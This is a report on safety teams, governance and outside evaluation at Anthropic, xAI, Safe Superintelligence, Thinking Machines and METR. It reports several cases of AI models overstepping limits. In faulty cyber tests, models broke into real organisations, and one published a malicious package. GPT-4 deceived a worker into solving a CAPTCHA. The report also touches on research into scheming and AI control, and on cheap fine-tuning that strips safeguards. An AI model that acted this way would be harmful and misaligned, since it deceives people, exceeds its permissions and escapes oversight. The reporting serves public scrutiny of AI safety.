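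As the models improved, the safety groups' findings began to affect how Anthropic released them. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it launched the model with stronger security and filters that block dangerous answers. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems. The decision to hold the model back resembled the one in 2022, but Anthropic could afford it more easily because its other models were bringing in billions.

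### Where the safety staff work

Anthropic spreads its safety work over several groups, of which four matter most here.

| Group | Work | Leading figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment science | Studies how models come to pursue aims nobody intended, and how to detect it | Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger |
| Interpretability | Looks inside models for the mechanisms behind their behaviour | Chris Olah |
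| Safeguards | Builds and runs filters, monitoring and account bans, and does research on them | Mrinank Sharma led the research team until February 2026 |
| Frontier Red Team | Tests models for dangerous capabilities, mainly in biology and cyberattacks | Logan Graham |

Interpretability has had the most continuity. Its leader, Olah, led the same kind of work at OpenAI and is hard to replace because he is one of Anthropic's founders. The Frontier Red Team, unusually, developed within the policy organisation under Jack Clark, another founder. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with its economic and social research in a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. The team's testers therefore don't report to a product manager, though policy staff also have a reputation to protect.

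Anthropic has kept hiring safety leaders from OpenAI since Leike and John Schulman arrived in 2024, although Schulman stayed only about six months. Andrea Vallone joined Leike's alignment team in January 2026. At OpenAI she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of mental distress or become emotionally dependent on it. Companies often treat this as a matter for product safeguards rather than alignment research.

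### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Its directors decide how to weigh that purpose against profit, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of them.

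Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says it has tried to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. In 2023 it gave the Trust a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect and remove directors. The number of directors the Trust could elect rose in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 for a government job.

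According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the Trust gained a majority on the board only on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive decides tied votes unless he has a conflict of interest.

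The Trust's majority lasted about a month, and for roughly the next five months Dario Amodei could break a tied vote. The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat, and it is unclear why they didn't.

Outsiders also could not judge how secure the Trust was. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. loops points out that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October, and that the voting agreement might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The company's certificate of incorporation does give the Trust one useful right, to be notified before Anthropic takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

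### What the listing documents say about control

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, divides the company's common stock into five classes, one of which the public can buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also traces part of the design to the New York Times.

| Class | Holder | What it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
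| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | A financial stake and one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | A financial stake, with no general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Power to elect and remove most directors, with no financial stake |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, with no financial stake |
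| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters, with no financial stake |

Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share generally follows the Class A votes. A serious disagreement among the founders could therefore leave the decision to public shareholders.

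According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the Trust can stop company decisions. It also says the Trust picks four of the seven directors, which overstates the Trust's control over the fourth.

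Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee. She can therefore help vet the Trust's own nominee.

The Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and the prospectus gives it no role in daily management or strategy. To stop a launch that Amodei supported, the trustees could choose three directors who agreed with them, but they would still need the vote of the seventh, whom they can't replace alone. thezvi also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Directors who won the vote could then face the threat of a mass walkout, as OpenAI's did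 in 2023.

The people chosen so far are experienced in business and government. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a White House official in Donald Trump's first term. When the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said it needed leaders who understood AI's role in competition between nations, according to Anthropic. thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, since these directors would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them that a model was dangerous, though they could probably spot a badly run company themselves.

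The structure protects Anthropic from outside investors. A hedge fund that wanted Claude's safeguards relaxed could not vote out the board. After most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. The structure offers much less protection if the founders want to go faster. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust could hold the company accountable on AI safety only up to a point.

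### The pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own requirements for security and release. Anthropic promised that if a model reached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready, it would pause training until they were. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe.

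The policy also created a responsible scaling officer, who has to make sure the company follows it. Under the 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model has adequate safeguards. Sam McCandlish held the job first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

Both men are founders and belong to the group that votes the Class F share. This gives the officer far more authority than any head of Preparedness has had at OpenAI, and also one of the largest financial interests in the releases he reviews. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, though they may still want more money to donate.

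Anthropic had started to loosen the policy well before 2026. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models at that level to exclude some attacks by insiders.

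Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to pausing only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals and has the company report publicly on its progress, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and the measures against them.

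Anthropic said its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that governments would turn such policies into law, but they mostly had not. It also thought no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help, and argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

That last argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise anyway. The old commitment was valuable because it would have applied even when stopping would hurt the company. A company with a comfortable lead loses the least by waiting, so a promise limited to that case requires much less, and Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Unclear test results are also a strange reason to remove a pause, since they might lead a cautious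 company to stop.

However, Anthropic is not known to have paused training under the old policy, so nobody can say whether it would have kept its word. Version 3.0 may be a more accurate description of how the company would have behaved. The Risk Reports also give outsiders regular information that the 2023 policy did not require Anthropic to publish.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) cites the change as one of several cases in which a safety policy gave way to competition. In another, Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement in which it doesn't store a business customer's prompts and answers, and then reversed the decision. Stored records make it easier to investigate misuse, but many companies don't want a supplier to keep their data. thezvi lists data retention among the problems that hurt Anthropic's sales in the third quarter.

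### Test incidents and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations. Faulty set-ups in its cyber tests, going back to April, had given the models access to real systems. In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic described its response in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks or workplaces in which a model practises) for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

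These measures had engineers fixing security holes instead of building products to sell. But 150 people are about 3% of Anthropic's staff, and customers also pay for reliability and privacy. The pause in training was narrower than OpenAI's in September.

On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. thezvi reads the prospectus as taking the same position, that any measure beyond the evaluators has to apply to the whole industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic also presents recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, as central to its business and says it would lose to its rivals without it.

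Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is hard to reconcile with a policy of not slowing down unilaterally. He may have meant that Anthropic will hold back a particular model until it passes its tests, which is a smaller promise than slowing the company's overall progress.

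Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has gone further. Zarkesh writes that it has recently delayed its next frontier pretraining run and reassigned a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so deliberately delaying it would be a much bigger sacrifice than pausing some later training. However, he mentions the delay only in passing, without saying how long it is or what prompted it. He had left the company by about the end of August, so he may know of these changes second-hand. But he is now a critic of Anthropic and would have little reason to invent something to its credit.

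### What departing staff said

Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. In two years at Anthropic he had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes much of his letter, in which he wrote that "the world is in peril", not only from AI or bioweapons but from many connected crises. He planned to explore a degree in poetry.

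Newspapers emphasised the first phrase, but his comment on Anthropic was more specific. He wrote that he had seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that Anthropic constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter as too vague to mean much. The letter does not name any decision he thought wrong, and he was proud of what he had achieved there. It shows that a senior safety researcher felt commercial or other pressure, but not that Anthropic overruled him.

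Jacob Coxon was much blunter in September. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), he said AI companies were gambling with people's lives and resigned because he thought Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which probably cost him a lot of money.

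Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He presumably meant a plan for keeping much more capable systems under control. Joe Carlsmith had said something similar about every AI company before he joined Anthropic. Still, it was remarkable for a manager to say this a few weeks before his company asked the public for $81 billion, and it suggests that safety staff there can speak fairly freely. It is less clear whether his statement changed anything.

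Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how models learn to operate computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He was not on a safety team. In the letter, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he says he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He believes its leaders are sincere, and thinks their sincerity is part of the problem.

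People at Anthropic who think it is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and almost any compromise that does so can seem justified. They also have a reason to think badly of competitors, especially OpenAI, because a kinder view would weaken the case for racing them. Zarkesh says he did not see how far this had affected his judgement until he left. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race, both because it has improved its models and because Chinese developers train theirs on Claude's answers. He also thinks its hostile view of China and its competitors has held back cooperation.

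This account of how good intentions can go wrong is persuasive but hard to test. Anthropic's leaders might distrust OpenAI because it suits them, or because several of them worked there and had bad experiences. Some distrust is also reasonable after the past year's incidents. Zarkesh himself gives Anthropic much credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices.

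He suggests that the next conflict may be over how to pace AI development. OpenAI has published figures on how well its base models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress, and he regards this as a step towards an agreed method. He concedes that the measure is a poor guide to how dangerous a finished model is, and that OpenAI may prefer it out of self-interest. He worries that Anthropic could find a sound objection to every such scheme, and that even its own staff might not be able to tell whether they were objecting for safety or to stay ahead.

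## Safety staff at xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company, which within a few years had customers, shareholders and competitors to stay ahead of. Three newer startups, all founded by people who had held senior positions at OpenAI, also promised to do better than the existing labs. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

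### xAI's promises and its framework

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He called the company a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His theory, which nobody has tested on a system powerful enough for it to matter, was that an AI built to seek the truth would find people interesting and want to keep them around.

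xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to the public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission. The change probably made little practical difference, since Musk controlled xAI either way.

xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety, according to Fortune (2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised the company from outside. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, who interviewed former employees for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported that the safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. In early December, three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. One of them, Norman Mu, listed xAI's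 first risk framework and first model cards among his team's achievements. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. The company published a model card about six weeks later.

The version of the framework that xAI (2025) dated 30 December sets two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions from an internal list of restricted biology and chemistry topics.
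- It must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Numerical limits like these are easier to check than a promise to manage risks responsibly. But the first limit covers only how often a model refuses, and there is no separate limit on how much it could help someone who got round the refusals. The second limit is very lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would pass. MASK is designed to tempt models to lie, so this is not a rate for ordinary conversations.

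The framework gives each risk an "owner" but doesn't name the owners or any committee that decides on releases. xAI can release a model despite a bad test result if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Employees may report breaches anonymously, though California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer this anyway. A newer version, xAI (2026), draws on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

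### Grok's sexualised images

In its December framework, xAI treats Grok's presence on the social network X as a safeguard, because people can comment on its answers in public and the company says it watches and responds quickly. The framework is mainly about catastrophes, but a scandal over sexualised images that same week showed that public scrutiny can achieve little if managers don't act on it.

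Users had complained for months that Grok would "undress" real women in photos. One post about it in June 2025 got more than 27 million views. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that these teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. In December, xAI built its editing tools into X for anyone with an account.

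The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Even if the estimate is several times too high, this was a serious failure, and xAI had plenty of warning. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that xAI fixed bugs immediately when people found ways round its rules.

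xAI's incentives pointed the other way. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to Grok. The app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's rankings into the top ten, and its daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. The scandal probably contributed to this.

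xAI did start recruiting more safety staff afterwards, including people to detect abuse and protect children. Musk and the company did not answer the reporters' detailed questions.

### What former xAI employees said

Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, quotes two former employees anonymously. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI," and claimed that the company had let the safety team go and kept little review beyond basic filters, such as those for images of child abuse. He also said that the company made many decisions about what to ship in a group chat that included Musk and the whole staff. A safety researcher would probably have found it hard to insist on a delay there. The other former employee said that engineers put changes straight into the product, for a long time without any human review, and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship.

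Musk published a new organisation chart that month with four areas: the main Grok model and its voice features, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate entire companies in software. It showed no safety team, though safety staff could have been working inside the four areas. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on honesty and sycophancy, so somebody was still running tests after the reorganisation. The second employee's claim of "zero safety" is therefore an exaggeration. But accounts of the small headcount, ignored warnings and missing reviews come from more than one set of reporters, and together they are decent evidence of neglect.

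Devin Kim, an early employee, claims in a lawsuit that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Kim led work on research infrastructure and on tools for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). He says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored this. Field's sources blame Musk instead. Both accounts could be partly true if Musk wanted tests for catastrophic risks and also wanted Grok to say whatever users asked for.

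Kim alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law. SB 53 protects warnings about dangers that are legal, but it took effect after xAI fired him, so his lawyers probably needed an argument like this. These are Kim's allegations, and xAI and its owner did not immediately comment.

### The merger with SpaceX

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). Ba, a co-founder, left within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026) that only two of the twelve co-founders remained by mid-March, and that Musk admitted xAI "wasn't built right" the first time. Another co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, had left in August 2025 to start an investment firm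 that would support safety research.

Musk said some of the departures in February were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds that several people used money from the merger to start their own companies. The large payout seems to have made leaving xAI easier, whereas OpenAI's threat to cancel equity kept its former staff quiet.

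The merger added a layer of management above xAI without making it less dependent on Musk, who also controls SpaceX. It did lead to more disclosure, because securities law required SpaceX to tell investors about xAI's problems before listing its shares in June 2026. SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry a heightened risk of exploitative or nonconsensual images, and that regulators have already shut Grok out of some markets. The law did not require SpaceX to remove these modes.

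Outsiders used the listing to put pressure on the company. Several AI safety nonprofits sent a letter to investors, WIRED reported. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-wrote it, said xAI had the worst safety practices of the leading developers "nearly across the board". Hedley's organisation campaigns for stricter standards, so he is not neutral, but he has also criticised OpenAI. An investor group also complained that SpaceX had left Musk's remark about rebuilding xAI out of its filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. The unit has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then, in October 2026, to SpaceXSI, for "Super Intelligence", according to the Russian site iXBT's *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026).

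### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to sell nothing

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. SSI planned to sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. Its founders said this would protect both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever told Bloomberg that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not as in the trust and safety teams that moderate websites.

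SSI's plan fixes a problem Sutskever had experienced at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team had to ask managers for computing power that the company also wanted for its products. SSI has no product team competing for chips and no launch dates to meet.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, when it had about ten employees. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion, reportedly at a valuation of $32 billion. Its backers included Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia.

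SSI still faces some commercial pressure even though it sells nothing. Those who invested at a $32 billion valuation can double their money only if the company is later valued at more than $64 billion, and SSI has to give them a reason to expect that. If it spent $1 billion a year, its $3 billion would last three years, and it would then have to persuade investors again. They might ask for evidence of progress in capabilities, which is easier to demonstrate than safety.

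Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, according to CNBC. After Sutskever refused, Meta hired SSI's chief executive, Gross, who left at the end of June. Sutskever became chief executive, with Levy as president. Since Gross was not the company's scientific leader, his exit is weak evidence of trouble with its safety work. It does show that a richer company can damage a startup it fails to buy by hiring away its chief executive, even if the startup has no customers.

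By late 2025 Sutskever had become less sure of SSI's plan to release nothing before superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time. He had also come to think it important for people to see powerful AI in use before it became superintelligent. This is a reasonable safety argument, because gradual releases let outsiders find problems while they are still small. But early releases would also bring in revenue, so the argument deserves some suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back from selling at first, but soon began.

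At that point SSI had released no model and published no safety framework. In the interview Sutskever said he wanted to build an AI that cares about all sentient life, but he would not describe his main technical ideas. Outsiders therefore can't check whether SSI's methods are safer than its competitors', or how many of its researchers work on safety rather than capabilities. The secrecy also prevents competitors from copying a good safety technique, although it may stop careless ones from copying a powerful method.

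### Safety leaders at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines recruited two people who had run safety work at OpenAI. Lilian Weng, the former head of Safety Systems, became a co-founder. John Schulman, who had led alignment research, first went to Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. He left in February 2025 and became chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Neither title is a safety post, so their influence depends more on seniority than on formal power over releases.

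Murati set up Thinking Machines as a public benefit corporation. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. The Information reported that her vote on the board would outweigh those of all the other directors combined. That would let her protect a safety decision from investors, or reject one that every other director supported.

At its launch, Thinking Machines promised to prevent misuse of its models, share what it learned about building safe systems, and help outside alignment researchers by releasing code, data and model specifications (written descriptions of how a model should behave). There is some evidence that it kept the last two promises. Schulman co-wrote "Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models", an October 2025 study led by a researcher at Anthropic. The study tested twelve models from four companies on scenarios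 in which two reasonable values conflict. The models' answers differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and such disagreement often pointed to a place where a company's specification contradicted itself or left out a case.

The company's first product, Tinker, came out the same month. Customers use it to retrain other developers' open models without running the hardware themselves. This gives researchers outside the large companies some of the access that used to require a job at one. Redwood Research was an early user and trained a model for experiments on keeping untrustworthy AI under control.

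Tinker can also help people remove a model's safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, was enough to undo much of its safety training. Thinking Machines initially vetted everyone who wanted access to Tinker. Anyone with the right hardware can already retrain an open model, so Tinker probably adds more convenience than new danger.

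Thinking Machines lost three of its six co-founders within about four months. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Murati announced that Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, was leaving, and OpenAI said the same day that it had hired him, his fellow co-founder Luke Metz and another researcher, Sam Schoenholz. None of the three co-founders had been a safety leader, and Weng and Schulman were both still at the company immediately after the January exits.

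### What a new company can choose

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) put off selling anything, and Thinking Machines found a first product that is useful to safety researchers. But Musk, Sutskever and Murati each kept the decisive authority at their companies, and none is known to have given safety staff the power to stop a release. SSI is unusual because nearly everyone there is supposed to be working on safety, yet a researcher who thinks the main project is dangerous would have to persuade Sutskever, who designed it.

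| Company | Independence | Incentives | Continuity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Musk controls the parent company, and many release decisions took place in a staff chat | Time spent with Grok, and SpaceX's share price | Poor. Most founders and several safety leaders left |
| SSI | Sutskever leads both the company and its research | No customers, but investors who expect a very large return | Two of three founders stayed after Gross left |
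| Thinking Machines | Murati can reportedly outvote the board | Revenue from researchers and developers | Half the founders left by January 2026, but not the two former safety leaders |

The evidence against xAI is much stronger because it has a popular product, former employees who talk to reporters, and regulators who demand documents. SSI has no popular product and has had little scrutiny from former employees or regulators. Its lack of public information would be expected whether it was careful or careless about safety. Thinking Machines is in between, since its first product relied on models that other developers had already trained and documented.

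California's SB 53 requires only "large" frontier developers to publish a safety framework. A company is large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Safe Superintelligence could therefore train an extremely powerful model without publishing a framework, as long as its revenue stayed below that threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents to the state, and its safety staff would have the act's whistleblower protection.

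## Outside evaluators and the return of researchers to nonprofits

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started a group that tests other people's models, whereas Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI and founded companies to build AI. The group began in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. It is now an independent nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* puts its staff at around 35, about the size of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in 2024.

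### From ARC's tests to METR

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let Barnes's team test whether several early versions could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves to other computers or getting money. The models mostly couldn't, although in one test, one persuaded a worker on a jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

The team was not allowed to fine-tune GPT-4, meaning to train it further on the test tasks. A model that fails a task may succeed after a little more training, which anyone who stole the model could provide. The team also never got the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could process more text at once. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody could reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities until ARC had tested that version and done its own fine-tuning.

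On 19 September 2023, METR announced that it planned to leave ARC, and it took its present name that December. In between, it published an argument for responsible scaling policies, the kind of document Anthropic had just adopted.

In 2024 METR said that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected its results to affect a release. METR had to raise money, but it described the tests modestly and accurately as informal pilots or research collaborations.

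Testers got more access after that. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model. It named the testers as METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes.

But METR had come to think that testing models before launch was not enough. In January 2025 it argued that a model can be dangerous before its public release, as the Hugging Face breach showed 18 months later. To assess such risks, an evaluator has to know how a company uses its models internally.

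METR therefore started reviewing the companies' own risk reports. For a review it published in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI that automates research did not adequately support its conclusion. That part relied on a survey about the use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic evidently did not punish METR for the criticism, since it gave METR far more access five months later.

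### Other destinations for company staff

Apollo Research, run by Marius Hobbhahn, studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue aims they did not intend. It started in 2023 under a nonprofit. It now sells a monitoring product called Watcher as well as publishing its findings.

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if nobody can trust them. It relied heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy in its early years. Transluce, also a nonprofit, builds tools for examining models. Its co-founder Jacob Steinhardt wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five other researchers and, unlike most of them, never stayed at a company for long.

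Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly because he could not publish on everything he thought important. He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on how AI companies should be audited but does not audit them itself.

Some people went to work for governments. Geoffrey Irving joined Britain's AI Security Institute from DeepMind, and Christiano worked at the American institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers, not companies, fund both institutes, but they still need a company's permission to test its products early. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with them as voluntary. Under its agreement, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws in it.

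### Benton and Engels

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He had planned to explain his departure later, but Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September made him want to do it sooner.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He thinks that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win. He believes that the technical means to do this can be built but the political will is missing, and that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims.

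He doubts the political will can appear while only the companies can see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems, or set off a very rapid cycle of self-improvement, without the public finding out. He wants METR to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have a reason to address the risks. He also wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and minimum standards for safety frameworks, with outsiders checking that companies meet them.

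Benton writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building and feel trapped in the race. He attributes part of the difference between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's much worse one to luck. He does not accuse Anthropic of overruling him, and his complaint differs from Leike's in 2024, which was about how one company treated one team. If Benton is right, treating a safety team well would not be enough, even at a well-meaning company.

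Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR around the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both men moved into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems.

Two people are too few to call a migration, but leaving a company for a nonprofit has become much easier than it was when the first researchers moved the other way. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, though it still has no shares to offer. At that salary, $71 million would pay 35 people for four years.

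### What evaluators still need from the companies

Unlike MIRI's mathematicians, outside evaluators need a company's cooperation, because the company owns the systems they want to examine. The company also chooses which evaluators get access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, experts see this as a threat to evaluators' independence. An evaluator that expects to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if the company never asks it to be.

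Payment from AI companies is less of a conflict of interest for METR than for some other evaluators. METR has said that it takes no payment from these companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and compute credits to run them. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with funding or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the results. Even under that policy, an assessor with few other clients would have a reason to please OpenAI in order to win the next contract.

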